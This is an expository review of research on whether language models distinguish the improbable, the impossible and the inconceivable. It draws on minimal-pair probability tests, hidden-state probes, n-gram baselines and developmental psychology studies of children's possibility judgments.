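# Do learned models represent what is possible, or only what is frequent?

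## What does it mean for a model to be sensitive to possibility?

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues, and a video model learns from video to predict how a scene continues. This training material contains a great deal of information about what is common, but less direct information about what could happen, since many possible events have never happened and many impossible ones appear in novels and films. Philosophers and psychologists call judgments about what could, could not or must be the case modal judgments. Researchers have begun to ask whether learned models make such judgments, and on what basis.

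Much of the work on language models uses sentences that share a beginning and differ in their last few words. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote seventy sets of such sentences by hand for *Shades of Zero*. One set begins "baking a cake inside" and ends with an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or a sigh. Each ending puts the event in a different modal category, a class based on whether the event could happen. Baking a cake inside an oven is probable, meaning possible and commonplace. Baking one inside an airfryer is improbable, meaning that the laws of our world allow it but people seldom do it. Baking one inside a freezer is impossible because thermodynamics rules it out, though one can imagine a world with other laws in which freezers bake. Baking one inside a sigh is inconceivable. A sigh has no inside that could hold a cake, so the concepts do not fit together, and there is no world, whatever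 its laws, in which one could check whether the event happens. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same categories and illustrates them with chilling a drink using ice, snow, fire or yesterday.

Some sentences don't fit clearly into one category. Washing your hair with a rainbow might break a law of physics, or it might break the rule that the verb "wash" requires a liquid. A reader who thinks of tiramisu may decide that you can, loosely speaking, bake a cake in the cold. The inconceivable sentences are inconceivable only when read literally. A reader could make sense of one by supposing that "the number five" is the name of a blow-drier, a kind of reinterpretation that Hu and colleagues call "coercion". Each inconceivable sentence also puts an abstract noun where the verb requires a concrete thing, so a model that tracked only whether nouns are concrete could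 identify these sentences without representing what is conceivable.

In the weakest sense, a model is sensitive to possibility if some measurable property of the model differs systematically between the airfryer sentences and the freezer sentences. The dispute is about what causes this difference.

### Probabilities and hidden states

A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To obtain the probability of a whole sentence, one multiplies these together:

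P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The result is the string probability. Since a product of many small numbers soon becomes unmanageably small, researchers usually report the sum of the logarithms instead. A closely related quantity is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a continuation c has after a prefix p:

S(c | p) = −log P(c | p)

Suppose that after "baking a cake inside", a model gives "an oven" a probability of one quarter and "a sigh" a probability of about one in a million (2⁻²⁰). With logarithms to base 2, their surprisals are 2 and 20, where a higher surprisal means a less expected continuation.

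The shared beginning is there for a reason. If two sentences have the same prefix, its probability is a factor in both products and cancels when one compares them:

log P(p, c₁) − log P(p, c₂) = S(c₂ | p) − S(c₁ | p)

The comparison then depends only on the endings. Two sentences that differ only in the feature being tested form a minimal pair, but endings often differ in other ways too, which makes the comparison less fair. An ending's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer ending tends to have a lower probability. Hu and colleagues average over the ending's tokens for this reason. Endings can also differ in word frequency, as "airfryer" is a rarer word than "oven" in any context. Finally, a sentence can change category if it continues past the ending. For example, "washing your hair with applause" becomes ordinary when followed by "playing on a speaker in the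 bathroom". Hu and colleagues therefore put a full stop after each ending when they test neural models.

A string probability measures how likely a piece of text is, not how likely the event it describes is. After "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", the word "dragon" is a good prediction, although dragons don't exist. People also tend to write about the unusual and leave the obvious unsaid, a pattern known as reporting bias. A string probability therefore depends on how likely the event is, but also on how rare the words are, the genre of the passage and the writer's reasons for mentioning the event.

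One can also look inside the model. It turns incoming tokens into output probabilities through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of numbers long. This list is called the hidden state. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, each sentence becomes a point in a high-dimensional space. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. To score a sentence along that direction, one multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the products.

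In a toy example with two coordinates, suppose that a model's hidden states average (3, 1) for sentences about possible events and (1, 1) for sentences about impossible ones. The difference between the averages is (2, 0). We can score a new sentence by taking the dot product of its hidden state with this difference. A sentence at (2.5, 4) scores 5 and one at (1.2, 4) scores 2.4, so the first looks more like a description of a possible event. The second coordinate doesn't affect the score, whatever it tracks. Lepori and colleagues derive such directions from pairs of modal categories and call them modal difference vectors.

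Finding such a direction does not settle much by itself. The model computes its output probabilities from its hidden states, so a direction that sorts events by category could just be encoding probability. The model also may not use the direction when producing text, even if it sorts sentences well.

### Three accounts of the difference

Two test events help show where the explanations differ. One is chilling a drink with a frozen door hinge, which anyone with a freezer could do, though we will suppose that no training text mentions it. The other is a dragon breathing fire, which is impossible but appears in many stories.

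On the frequency account, sensitivity to possibility reflects how often words and word sequences occurred in training. An n-gram model is the purest example, since it predicts the next word by counting how often it followed the preceding words in a corpus. In such a model, the frozen hinge has a count of zero, and so does chilling a drink with a red-hot hinge. Only the counts of shorter fragments, such as "frozen" or "door hinge", distinguish the two. The dragon scores far higher than either. If the frequency account is right, unmentioned possible events should look no more possible than unmentioned impossible ones, and popular fictions should look more possible than both.

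The association account allows more, because it traces the sensitivity to knowledge of which words or scenes tend to go together, and this knowledge extends to combinations that never occurred. "Frozen" is associated with "chill" and "drink", so the frozen hinge may well score higher than the red-hot one even though both are new. The account makes the same prediction as before for the dragon, since dragons, breath and fire go together in text. It predicts mistakes where relatedness doesn't match possibility. For example, chilling a drink with a photograph of ice is impossible, but the words are closely related.

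According to the structure account, the model has an internal variable for possibility that varies independently of probability, responds to changed premises and drives its answers. The model should then represent the frozen hinge as possible, provided it has learned that cold metal draws heat from a liquid. It should represent the dragon as impossible in our world but possible once a story has established that there are dragons. The account does not predict a low string probability for "fire-breathing dragon", because a good predictor of text has to expect the phrase in a fairy tale. High probabilities for fictional events are therefore compatible with all three accounts, and output probabilities alone are a poor way to choose among them.

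The association and structure accounts are the hardest to tell apart. As the associations expand to cover which things are cold, which conduct heat and which have an inside, they begin to resemble the knowledge that the structure account requires. Their predictions differ when a text changes a premise. If the text stipulates that fire is cold in the world it describes, the learned association between fire and heat remains just as strong, but a variable for possibility should take a different value for the drink chilled with fire.

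Another test is consistency. If a model judges an event possible, its judgment should not change when a specific noun is replaced with a more general one. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that systems built on language models make inconsistent inferences about plausibility when terms are replaced with more general or more specific ones. However, plausibility is not the same as possibility, and a model with inconsistent outputs could still have a more consistent internal representation.

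### One scale or several variables

The older question behind these accounts is whether the improbable, the impossible and the inconceivable differ in degree or in kind.

If improbable, impossible and inconceivable events differ only in degree, the categories are regions on a single scale of likelihood, separated by cut-off points. Hu and colleagues give a deliberately simple version in which improbable events have a likelihood of one in a hundred, impossible events one in a million and inconceivable events one in a trillion. On this view, two events with the same likelihood must belong to the same category, and an event less likely than an impossible one cannot be possible.

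Coin tosses are a problem for the single scale. Any particular sequence of forty fair tosses has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, a little under one in a trillion, so the cut-offs above would class it as inconceivable. Yet anyone can produce such a sequence by tossing a coin for a few minutes. A defender of the single scale can reply that people think of the event as "some jumble of heads and tails", which is nearly certain, rather than as the exact sequence. The reply has some merit, but it requires a rule for how finely to describe events, and likelihood does not provide one.

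If the difference is one of kind, at least one more variable is needed. A computer program can calculate the square root of 45, but if it is given the word "dog" instead, it stops with a type error rather than returning a very small number, because a word is not the sort of thing that has a square root. The proposal is that a mind responds to the inconceivable in the same way, whereas it can at least begin to evaluate the impossible. We can judge that a hamster can't lift a refrigerator from what we know about hamsters and weights. "The hamster entertained the refrigerator" fails before we can make that kind of judgment, because "entertain" requires something that can be entertained.

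Opponents object that this view may require too many types. One can mail only what is mailable and inflate only what is inflatable, so there might have to be as many types as verbs. Brain recordings do not settle the matter. In a study by Paczynski and Kuperberg that Hu and colleagues describe, a sentence in which a drummer strums a bass evoked a response called the N400, while a sentence in which a drum strums a bass evoked both the N400 and a further response, the P600. Other researchers have found similar neural responses to both kinds of violation. Behavioural work by Hu and colleagues counts against simple probability cut-offs in people, who distinguish impossible from inconceivable events while rating both about equally unlikely. For language models, Hu and colleagues consider graded probability the better explanation, but they acknowledge having no direct evidence against type-like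 computation.

A model's representation of possibility is "higher-dimensional" if its judgments of possibility cannot be reduced to one scale of likelihood, so that two events can be equally probable and still differ in a way that affects the model's answers. An additional dimension need not be a dimension of possibility, however. It might record how concrete the nouns are or how easy the scene is to picture. Graded judgments also don't show that there is only one scale, because things can differ in degree within a category that differs in kind from others. For example, adults rate it harder to levitate a bowling ball by magic than a basketball, though they know that both are impossible.

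### Claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of whether a model "understands possibility" often conflate three claims. The first is that the model represents possibility separately from probability. The second is that its judgments about what is possible change when the assumed laws change. The third is that it keeps track of several open alternatives at once, as a person who has lost her keys does when she considers that they could be in the car or in her coat.

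None of these abilities guarantees the others. A model could mark chilling a drink with fire as impossible, separately from how probable it is, and still mark it as impossible when told that fire is cold. A model could also revise such judgments correctly, one at a time, and still commit to a single continuation when several remain possible. And a program that lists every legal move for a chess piece keeps track of alternatives without representing how likely each move is or what would follow from different rules.

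Researchers who study children draw the same distinctions. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026) reviews children's answers when asked whether an event could ever happen. It excludes studies of how things might have turned out otherwise and of hidden toys that could be in any of several places. Results can differ from task to task. According to the review *Thinking about possibilities*, Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues found signs in the pupils of 14-month-old infants that they represent two mutually exclusive possibilities at once. But earlier studies found that children under four struggle to prepare for two such outcomes. The review leaves open whether infants lack only the ability to plan, or have some implicit access to alternatives but cannot reason about them.

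Knowledge learned from statistics can also be structured, since "learned from statistics" describes where a model's knowledge came from and "structured" describes its form. A network that learns addition from worked examples might store the sums it has seen, or it might learn to carry digits from one column to the next. The same statistics can produce either outcome, and testing the network on sums outside the training set would show which it had done.

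Something similar could happen with text. Internet text mixes news reports, fantasy and nonsense, and a model that tracked whether a passage describes the real world would have a better chance of predicting what comes next. Training a model to predict text therefore somewhat favors forming a variable for possibility, but doesn't guarantee it, because simpler associations may predict nearly as well. Hu and colleagues conclude that statistical learning over language may suffice for fine distinctions among events that never occur, but this leaves open whether those distinctions are of degree or of kind.

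### What children call impossible

Studies of language models often borrow a comparison between improbable and impossible events from developmental psychology. In *Improbable or impossible?*, Shtulman and Carey (2007) asked 48 children aged four to eight and 16 adults whether extraordinary events could occur in real life. Children of all ages agreed with adults that impossible events, such as turning applesauce back into an apple, could not happen. But they frequently said the same of events that adults consider merely improbable, such as keeping a zebra as a pet or drinking onion juice. The four- to six-year-olds mostly denied that these events could happen, and even the eight-year-olds accepted them much less often than adults did. Goulding and colleagues report many later replications, including some with children in China and Iran.

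Young children do not seem to have a single category for everything unlikely. If they see a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally accept that someone drawing without looking could get the red one. Both children and adults also take longer to judge improbable events than ordinary or impossible ones. Six- to eight-year-olds find onion juice easier to picture than an onion turning into a banana.

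*Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that this distinction appears early. The study tested 335 two- and three-year-olds with a gumball machine full of toys. A toy came out, and the experimenter taught the child a new word for it. The child had seen that type of toy make up half of the machine's contents, a small minority (down to one in forty) or none. Earlier work had shown that children learn better after events that seem to violate physical laws. Here 41% of the children picked out the right toy for the word after an even-odds draw, 42% after an improbable draw and 60% after an impossible one. Learning barely differed between the first two conditions and improved only when the draw was impossible, whereas a single scale of surprise would predict steady improvement as the odds fell. The measure is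 indirect, and the children had all the outcomes in front of them, as they do not when someone asks about pet zebras. Stahl and Feigenson also allow that the children may have had no concept of possibility as such, and simply failed to find any way the toy could have reached the chute.

One proposal is that children call an improbable event impossible when they try to think of circumstances that would cause it and find none. Another is that they search their memory for a precedent, a similar event that they know has happened. Children are more willing to accept that a pet zebra is possible after hearing about a pet elephant. An explanation of how juicers work makes them more willing to accept cauliflower juice if its example is pickle juice, but not if its example is apple juice. Neither proposal easily explains why young children also deny that people can break rules that the children themselves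 have broken.

Searching for precedents resembles what the association account says language models do, and adults seem to do it too. Most people agree that someone could live to 120 and that nobody could live to 200. Few could name the biological fact that makes the difference, but they have heard of people who lived somewhat past 100 and of nobody who came close to 200. If a model judges such cases by their resemblance to recorded ones, that alone doesn't make its judgment different from a person's.

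## Do language models rate impossible events as less likely than improbable ones?

If a language model distinguishes the impossible from the merely rare, the probabilities it assigns to sentences might show it. Researchers test this with pairs of sentences that differ in a single word or in word order, where one describes a possible event and the other an impossible one. The model gets a pair right if it assigns the possible event's sentence the higher probability. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing would score about one half. The test doesn't require asking the model a question, so it also works on base models, which have been trained only to predict text and not to follow instructions.

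Linguists developed this test to study grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) defines a minimal pair as two strings that express the same message, one of which contains exactly one error. Because the message is the same, a difference in probability is likely to come from the error. In pairs of events, the message differs. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" are equally grammatical but describe different events, so how much people write about each subject also affects the comparison.

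*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests of common sense often fail to separate impossible wrong answers from merely less typical ones. HellaSwag, a widely used test, asks how a short scene continues. In one item, a woman is trying to bathe a dog, and every wrong answer is possible, including an unlikely one in which she gets into the tub with the dog. A model could do well on such items without distinguishing the improbable from the impossible.

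### Laptops that buy teachers

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested five models on 1,215 pairs of short sentences from earlier studies. The models ranged from BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT (2023). Three read from left to right, so they give each sentence a probability in the usual sense. BERT and RoBERTa predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so Kauf and colleagues hid the words in turn and added up their log probabilities.

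Most of the 1,215 pairs don't involve anything impossible. The total counts 391 items twice, once in the active voice and once in the passive. Only 128 of these items contrast a possible event with a (mostly) impossible one, by swapping a person and a thing, as with the teacher and the laptop. Another 129 swap two people, so "The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny", which is unlikely but possible. The other 134 are controls in which both versions are plausible. A separate 395 pairs compare typical with less typical events, such as an actor winning an award or a battle.

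The five models' accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.98 on the laptop items, but only between 0.74 and 0.84 on the nanny items. People's average ratings were higher for the plausible version in every laptop item and in 95% of the nanny items. Their score on the laptop items was perfect partly because Kauf and colleagues kept only participants who rated the possible laptop sentences at least one point higher than the impossible ones on a seven-point scale. The larger models did better on the nanny items, but even MPT scored well below people.

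A single scale of likelihood, with no boundary between the possible and the impossible, would also produce such a gap, because two events are easier to put in order when they are further apart. When Kauf and colleagues rescaled people's plausibility ratings to run from 0 to 1, the ratings of the two versions differed by 0.78 on average for the laptop items and by only 0.38 for the nanny items.

A smaller set of 38 pairs, such as a cop arresting a criminal and a criminal arresting a cop, suggests that distance isn't the whole explanation. People's ratings differ by 0.76 on these pairs, almost as much as on the laptop items, yet the models averaged 0.85, compared with 0.96 for the laptops. One possible reason is that "laptop" is a strange subject for "bought" whatever follows, while a criminal could at least arrest someone. Kauf and colleagues checked whether sentences that mix people and things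 are easier in general, and found an average of 0.89 for the award and battle pairs. However, the subject in those pairs is always a person, so the models may still have been responding to the laptop being where a person belongs.

The study also has no pair that compares an improbable event with an impossible one. Across all the sentences, the impossible ones had lower probabilities than the unlikely ones, but these sentences were about different things. Michaelov and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Jones and colleagues in 2022, that made the direct comparison. In one item, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. On average, GPT-3 gave possible but unusual endings, such as leaves, higher probabilities than impossible ones, while BERT and RoBERTa did not do so consistently. Jones and colleagues did not report how often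 GPT-3 got individual items right. The original sentences were also balanced for how closely the endings relate to the context, so Jones and colleagues' study could not show what happens when the impossible ending is the more closely related one.

### When relatedness favors the impossible

Typical events are possible, and the words for them tend to be related to their context. A model could therefore pass many tests of possibility by following typicality or relatedness. Michaelov and colleagues designed their test so that these cues disagree. Their English sentences come from an experiment on human readers by Vega-Mendoza, Pickering and Nieuwland (2021), in which each beginning has several endings. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" can continue with:

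- "doctor", which is possible, typical and related to the context
- "patient", which is possible and related, but atypical
- "guest", which is possible, but atypical and unrelated
- "medication", which is impossible but related
- "stamp", which is impossible and unrelated

Medications and stamps can't discover anything because they are inanimate. Vega-Mendoza and colleagues designed the sentences so that readers would not take the impossible ones figuratively or as the beginning of a longer, sensible sentence. They also confirmed that people rated the impossible sentences as less plausible than the possible ones.

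Each English comparison uses 154 pairs, and each Mandarin comparison uses 57. The Mandarin sentences, from a study by Chow and Phillips, describe a student solving, hanging, baffling or restraining a math problem. Michaelov and colleagues tested base models from ten families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They report 35 models, but their table of English scores lists 40, and the averages below cover all 40.

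| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 0.99 | 0.955, 1.000 |
| doctor | medication | 0.93 | 0.858, 0.981 |
| patient | stamp | 0.95 | 0.871, 0.987 |
| patient | medication | 0.75 | 0.690, 0.794 |
| guest | stamp | 0.78 | 0.684, 0.845 |
| guest | medication | 0.32 | 0.168, 0.426 |

In the last row, every model gave the impossible ending a higher probability in more than half of the pairs. For example, models tend to give "The car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than the version that ends with "explorer". With 154 pairs, the standard error is about 0.04, so the best models are hard to distinguish from guessing, but the average is far below chance. The corresponding Mandarin scores average 0.34, and the highest is exactly 0.50.

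The models do better when the two endings are about equally related to the context. When both are related, or neither is, the models choose the possible one about three times in four. Their probabilities therefore contain some information about possibility, or at least about which nouns are animate, beyond relatedness. In Mandarin, this advantage nearly disappears when both endings are unrelated, with accuracy averaging 0.55.

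Michaelov and colleagues also compared typical endings with endings that were possible but atypical and off topic. The models rated the typical ending as more likely in 98% of these pairs, such as "doctor" over "guest". They did so less often when the alternative was impossible but on topic, such as "medication".

To separate the influences of relatedness, typicality and frequency, Michaelov and colleagues fitted a regression that uses all three properties of both the possible and the impossible ending to predict whether a model gets a given pair right. They measured relatedness with an older statistical method based on which words occur in similar documents, and typicality with human plausibility ratings. Models were more accurate when the possible ending was more related, more typical or more common, and less accurate when the impossible ending was.

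The evidence was strongest for word frequency. Leaving the possible ending's frequency out of the regression worsened the fit by 394 on the chi-squared scale, compared with 176 for its relatedness and 129 for its typicality. These figures measure the strength of the evidence for an effect rather than its size. Some of the mistakes may therefore occur only because the possible ending is a rare word, which Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confound. But the relatedness effect remains when the regression adjusts for frequency, so frequency can't account for it.

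### Size and training

Michaelov and colleagues tested whether larger models trained on more text stop making these mistakes. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. They compared ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each at 20 points in training.

From before training to the end, the largest Pythia model's accuracy rose from 0.44 to 1.00 on doctor against stamp and from 0.42 to 0.74 on patient against medication, but fell from 0.46 to 0.29 on guest against medication. All ten model sizes got worse on this last comparison, finishing between 0.25 and 0.38, and none did meaningfully better than chance at any point. One would expect this pattern if the models learn during training to rely on relatedness, which helps in most comparisons but hurts in this one.

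Michaelov and colleagues warn that the problem may get worse as models train on more data, but the evidence is mixed. Among the 40 models, the two Gemma 2 models scored 0.17 and 0.18 on the hardest comparison, while their Gemma 1 predecessors scored 0.40 and 0.41. But the Qwen2.5 models, from half a billion to 14 billion parameters, all scored between 0.34 and 0.40 with no clear trend. It is safer to conclude that size did not help within this range.

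### What a wrong preference shows

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on typicality and relatedness rather than knowledge of the world. Their results fit the association account well, since it predicts mistakes when an impossible event is more closely related to the context than a possible one. The results are weaker evidence against the structure account, because the probability of a string also depends on its topic and choice of words.

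A toy calculation shows why. Suppose a model has a separate variable for possibility, and being possible adds 3 to the base-2 logarithm of an ending's probability. Suppose also that being related to the context adds 6, and that the endings are otherwise alike. "Guest" then scores 3 higher than "stamp", because neither is related and only "guest" is possible. But "medication" scores 3 higher than "guest", because it gets 6 for being related while "guest" gets 3 for being possible. This model would get every pair of the hardest type wrong, even though possibility affects all its predictions.

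Training also does little to make a model rank such endings correctly. If one ending has a probability of one in ten million and another of one in a hundred million, swapping those probabilities barely changes how well the model predicts real text. Relatedness, however, helps the model predict a large share of the words in any document.

Kauf and colleagues have evidence that the probability a model assigns to a sentence mostly reflects the words in it. They compared each sentence's score with the score of a version that kept the same verb but swapped the nouns' roles. The two scores were positively correlated in the five models (0.57 to 0.95), while people's plausibility ratings for the laptop items were negatively correlated (−0.29). They conclude that the raw probability of an event description can't be used directly as a measure of the event's plausibility. *Large Language Model probabilities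 cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) raises a similar doubt about grammar rather than events.

Relatedness affects people's predictions too. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment by Metusalem and colleagues in which a visitor finally gets into an art museum "after waiting in a long", followed by "line", "painting" or "toothbrush". People were equally unlikely to suggest "painting" and "toothbrush" as endings, but while reading they responded to "painting" as more expected. Presumably none of them thought that ending described something possible. The probability a model gives a string may be closer to this quick expectation than to a considered judgment. Whether the model also has something like the considered judgment is a separate question, and Lepori and colleagues have had success separating the same kinds of sentences using hidden states.

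If we accept this defense of the models, their near-perfect scores in the easier comparisons lose their value as evidence along with the low ones. If preferring the brake to the explorer doesn't show that a model lacks a representation of possibility, then preferring the doctor to the stamp doesn't show that it has one. The structure account also requires a variable for possibility to drive the model's answers, but in these sentences any such variable is usually too weak to outweigh relatedness.

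### Impossible or inconceivable?

Kauf et al. and Michaelov et al. both use "impossible" for animacy violations, which are sentences that put an inanimate thing in a role only a living being can fill, such as a laptop buying something. Later work with more categories calls these sentences "inconceivable", because a laptop is the wrong sort of thing to be a buyer.

The older label has some justification. A laptop could buy a teacher in a cartoon where laptops act like people. One could say that the cartoon describes a world with different laws, which would make the event impossible in the report's sense. One could also say that it replaces the laptop with a person shaped like one, which would make the literal sentence inconceivable. The same two readings apply to stamps that discover cures.

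Calling animacy violations inconceivable rather than impossible changes what the experiments test. The hardest comparison in Michaelov and colleagues' study would then be between improbable and inconceivable events. The models' failure would be more striking, because relatedness would outweigh even a mismatch between concepts. But we would learn little from the study about events that break a physical law even though their concepts fit together, such as baking a cake in a freezer. Michaelov and colleagues note that animacy violations are only one kind of impossibility. The sweater full of water is closer to the freezer example, since sweaters and water are both concrete things and only their physical properties make the plan fail.

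### More recent models

The evidence on animacy violations comes from models released between 2018 and 2024. The newest in Michaelov and colleagues' study are from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 generations. All are base models with at most 14 billion parameters. The results do not show how the much larger systems of 2026 would do on the same pairs, or how any model would answer if asked directly whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

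*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on degrees of plausibility. In its framework, language models write sets of four sentences and other models evaluate them. In one set, someone catches a soccer ball on a soccer field, and the catcher is meant to be clearly plausible (a goalie), somewhat plausible (a referee), somewhat implausible (a hockey player) or clearly implausible (a ballerina). Even the ballerina could catch the ball, so the test has no category for impossible events.

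Eight annotators rated 120 such sentences. GPT-5.1, when allowed to reason at length, agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.530 and 0.529, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model's mistakes were concentrated in the middle of the range. It matched the intended category for 28 of the 30 clearly plausible sentences and 28 of the 30 clearly implausible ones, but for only 9 of the 30 somewhat plausible and 17 of the 30 somewhat implausible ones. All 11 combinations of model and setting that Baghel and colleagues examined missed the intended category for five of the somewhat implausible sentences. The annotators' own ratings also varied most for that category, so not all of these disagreements should be counted as model failures.

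Baghel and colleagues also tried to sort the sentences into the four categories using only probabilities from Qwen3-30B. Ranking the sentences in each set by string probability put 49 of the 120 in the intended category, compared with about 30 for random ranking. Describing the scene first and then measuring the probability of each agent raised the number to 58. Among models prompted to evaluate the sentences, the weakest got 69 right and GPT-5.1 got 82. Baghel and colleagues conclude that token probabilities can't capture the idea of something unusual but plausible.

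Their comparison supports a weaker conclusion. The prompted models received detailed instructions explaining the four categories, while the probabilities were computed without them. It is also unclear whether both methods were scored against the same reference labels. An earlier study, led by Kauf in 2024, found that probabilities estimated plausibility more reliably than direct questions did, though it used older models and simpler prompts. For the somewhat plausible sentences, which are closest to this report's improbable events, GPT-5.1 and the probabilities each matched the intended category for 9 of 30 sentences.

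## Can frequency in the training text explain the distinction?

Few people have written about baking a cake inside a freezer, which is impossible, or inside a sigh, which is inconceivable. A language model that tracked only how often events appear in its training text would have little basis for treating the two differently. Improbable events are easier to explain by frequency, since some people do bake cakes in air fryers and write about it. Comparing impossible events with inconceivable ones is therefore a useful test of the frequency account.

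### How people sort events that never happen

Hu and colleagues ran this comparison on people before running it on models. When 149 people sorted events from the seventy sets into categories, they could tell the impossible events from the inconceivable ones. In another experiment, 50 people rated how likely the events were. The average ratings for the two categories were 5.0 and 4.2, both near the bottom of the scale, and the difference was too small to explain how the first group told them apart.

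The ratings may understate what people know, because a rating scale has a lower limit. Someone who thinks one event has a one-in-a-million chance and another a one-in-a-trillion chance will rate both at zero. A model's log probabilities have no lower limit, so they can show differences between tiny probabilities that questionnaire ratings cannot.

Measuring response times can avoid the floor effect. In an earlier 2024 version of the study, Hu and colleagues analyzed how quickly 247 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Could someone bake a cake using an oven?" People were substantially faster to reject inconceivable events than impossible ones. A single scale could produce this pattern if judgments get easier as events get further from the line between possible and impossible. A mental type check could also produce it, by rejecting "chilling a drink using tomorrow" before the person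 tries to picture it.

People don't sharply separate impossible events from inconceivable ones either, so we shouldn't expect a model to do it perfectly. The 2024 version had 30 items and 30 sorters, who could label inconceivable events "nonsense". They chose that label for 28% of the events that break a physical law, and they called 21% of the inconceivable events merely "impossible".

### Neural models and a counting baseline

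Hu and colleagues measured the surprisal that each model assigned to each ending. The neural models ranged from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, and all of them assigned higher surprisal to the inconceivable endings than to the impossible ones. The effect sizes, which measure how far apart the two categories are, were between 1.16 and 1.52. This range is narrow, given that the largest model has more than 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. Even a small model can therefore learn to distinguish impossible endings from inconceivable ones.

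Hu and colleagues compared the neural models with a model that does nothing but count. It is called the ∞-gram model, and it comes from Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*. A traditional n-gram model looks at a fixed number of preceding words, usually no more than four, because a table of all the longer sequences would be too large to store. The ∞-gram model has no fixed limit. It takes the text so far, finds the longest stretch at the end of it that occurs anywhere in the corpus, and checks what followed that stretch:

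P∞(w | context) = count(s followed by w) / count(s)

Here s is the longest stretch that appears in the corpus, and w is the candidate next token. Suppose the text so far is "baking a cake inside a", and the longest stretch of it in the corpus is "a cake inside a", which occurs 50 times. If "box" comes next in 20 of those cases, its probability is 0.4. If "freezer" and "sigh" never come next, both have a probability of zero.

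The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Hu and colleagues smooth the estimates to give unseen endings a small probability. The simplest smoothing adds the same small amount to every count. "Freezer" and "sigh" would still get equal probabilities, since both have a count of zero after the same words.

The ∞-gram model is a strong baseline for predicting ordinary text. When Liu and colleagues tested it on human-written documents, it gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a model limited to sequences of five tokens. Much of its strength comes from text that repeats. When it could match at least fifteen preceding tokens, its share rose above 75%.

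For impossible versus inconceivable endings, the ∞-gram baseline had an effect size of only 0.39, with a p-value of 0.0502, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. This doesn't show that counting carries no information about the distinction, since the same small effect might well have been significant with somewhat more than seventy sets of sentences. The difference in effect size is stronger evidence than the p-value, because the neural models' effects are about three to four times as large.

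### What the baseline leaves out

The baseline's weak performance is evidence against one version of the frequency account, in which a model separates the categories by looking up how often each ending followed the longest matching stretch of text. It is not evidence against every version, because of how the ∞-gram model treats an ending it has never seen.

Many n-gram models "back off" to shorter sequences when a sequence has a count of zero. If "cake inside a freezer" never occurs, such a model falls back to "inside a freezer", then "a freezer", and finally "freezer" alone. The ∞-gram model backs off only when the context is missing from the corpus. If "a cake inside a" occurs, it backs off no further, even if the word being scored never follows. It therefore doesn't take into account that people often write "inside a freezer" and almost never write "inside a sigh". A simpler model that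 counted only three-word sequences could easily separate this pair without any information about cakes. A neural model could rely on the same short sequences.

The frequency of single words is a poorer explanation. For the 2024 version, Hu and colleagues looked up how often each ending occurs in Google Books. Endings for probable, improbable and physically impossible events didn't differ significantly in frequency, while endings for inconceivable events, such as "tomorrow" and "anger", were more common. If the models had favored endings only because they were common words, they would have assigned the inconceivable endings higher probabilities than the others, but they assigned them lower ones. This check covers only the older items and two models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but within those limits it is strong evidence against word frequency as the explanation.

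None of this rules out the association account. Freezers and cakes both belong in kitchens, and a text that mentions one is more likely than most to mention the other. Sighs have no such connection to baking. A model that had learned only which words tend to appear together would rate the freezer as more likely than the sigh, even if its training text never described anyone putting cake mix in a freezer and it had not learned that cakes need heat. Associations between kinds of words would also help, since concrete nouns often follow "inside a" and the inconceivable endings are abstract. Linguists have long considered this sort of explanation. Hu and colleagues cite Resnik's work from the 1990s, which proposed that the restrictions verbs place on their nouns are themselves statistical associations.

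One result from the 2024 version fits the association account particularly well. That version included magical events, such as chilling a drink using pixies or baking a cake using superpowers. People classified 74% of these as impossible and 77% of the inconceivable events as nonsense. The two language models gave magical endings lower surprisal than inconceivable ones on average, but this was the only neighboring pair of categories whose surprisals did not differ significantly. Pixies have little to do with cold drinks in ordinary writing, so a model that relies on association should give "pixies" almost as high a surprisal as an inconceivable ending like "tomorrow". A variable for possibility should separate the two, since we can imagine a world in which pixies chill drinks. However, the test had only 30 items, and the strangeness of the word could mask the effect of such a variable on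 surprisal.

More general evidence also suggests that associations and counts account for most of what models predict. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested how well three properties predict the probability a model gives each word in natural English sentences that were absent from its training data: how common the word is, its n-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to the words before it. Across more than 1,400 saved copies of models of different sizes and designs, these properties explained up to 98% of the variation in those probabilities. The n-gram estimates back off to shorter fragments, so they include evidence from phrases such as "inside a freezer", which the ∞-gram baseline misses.

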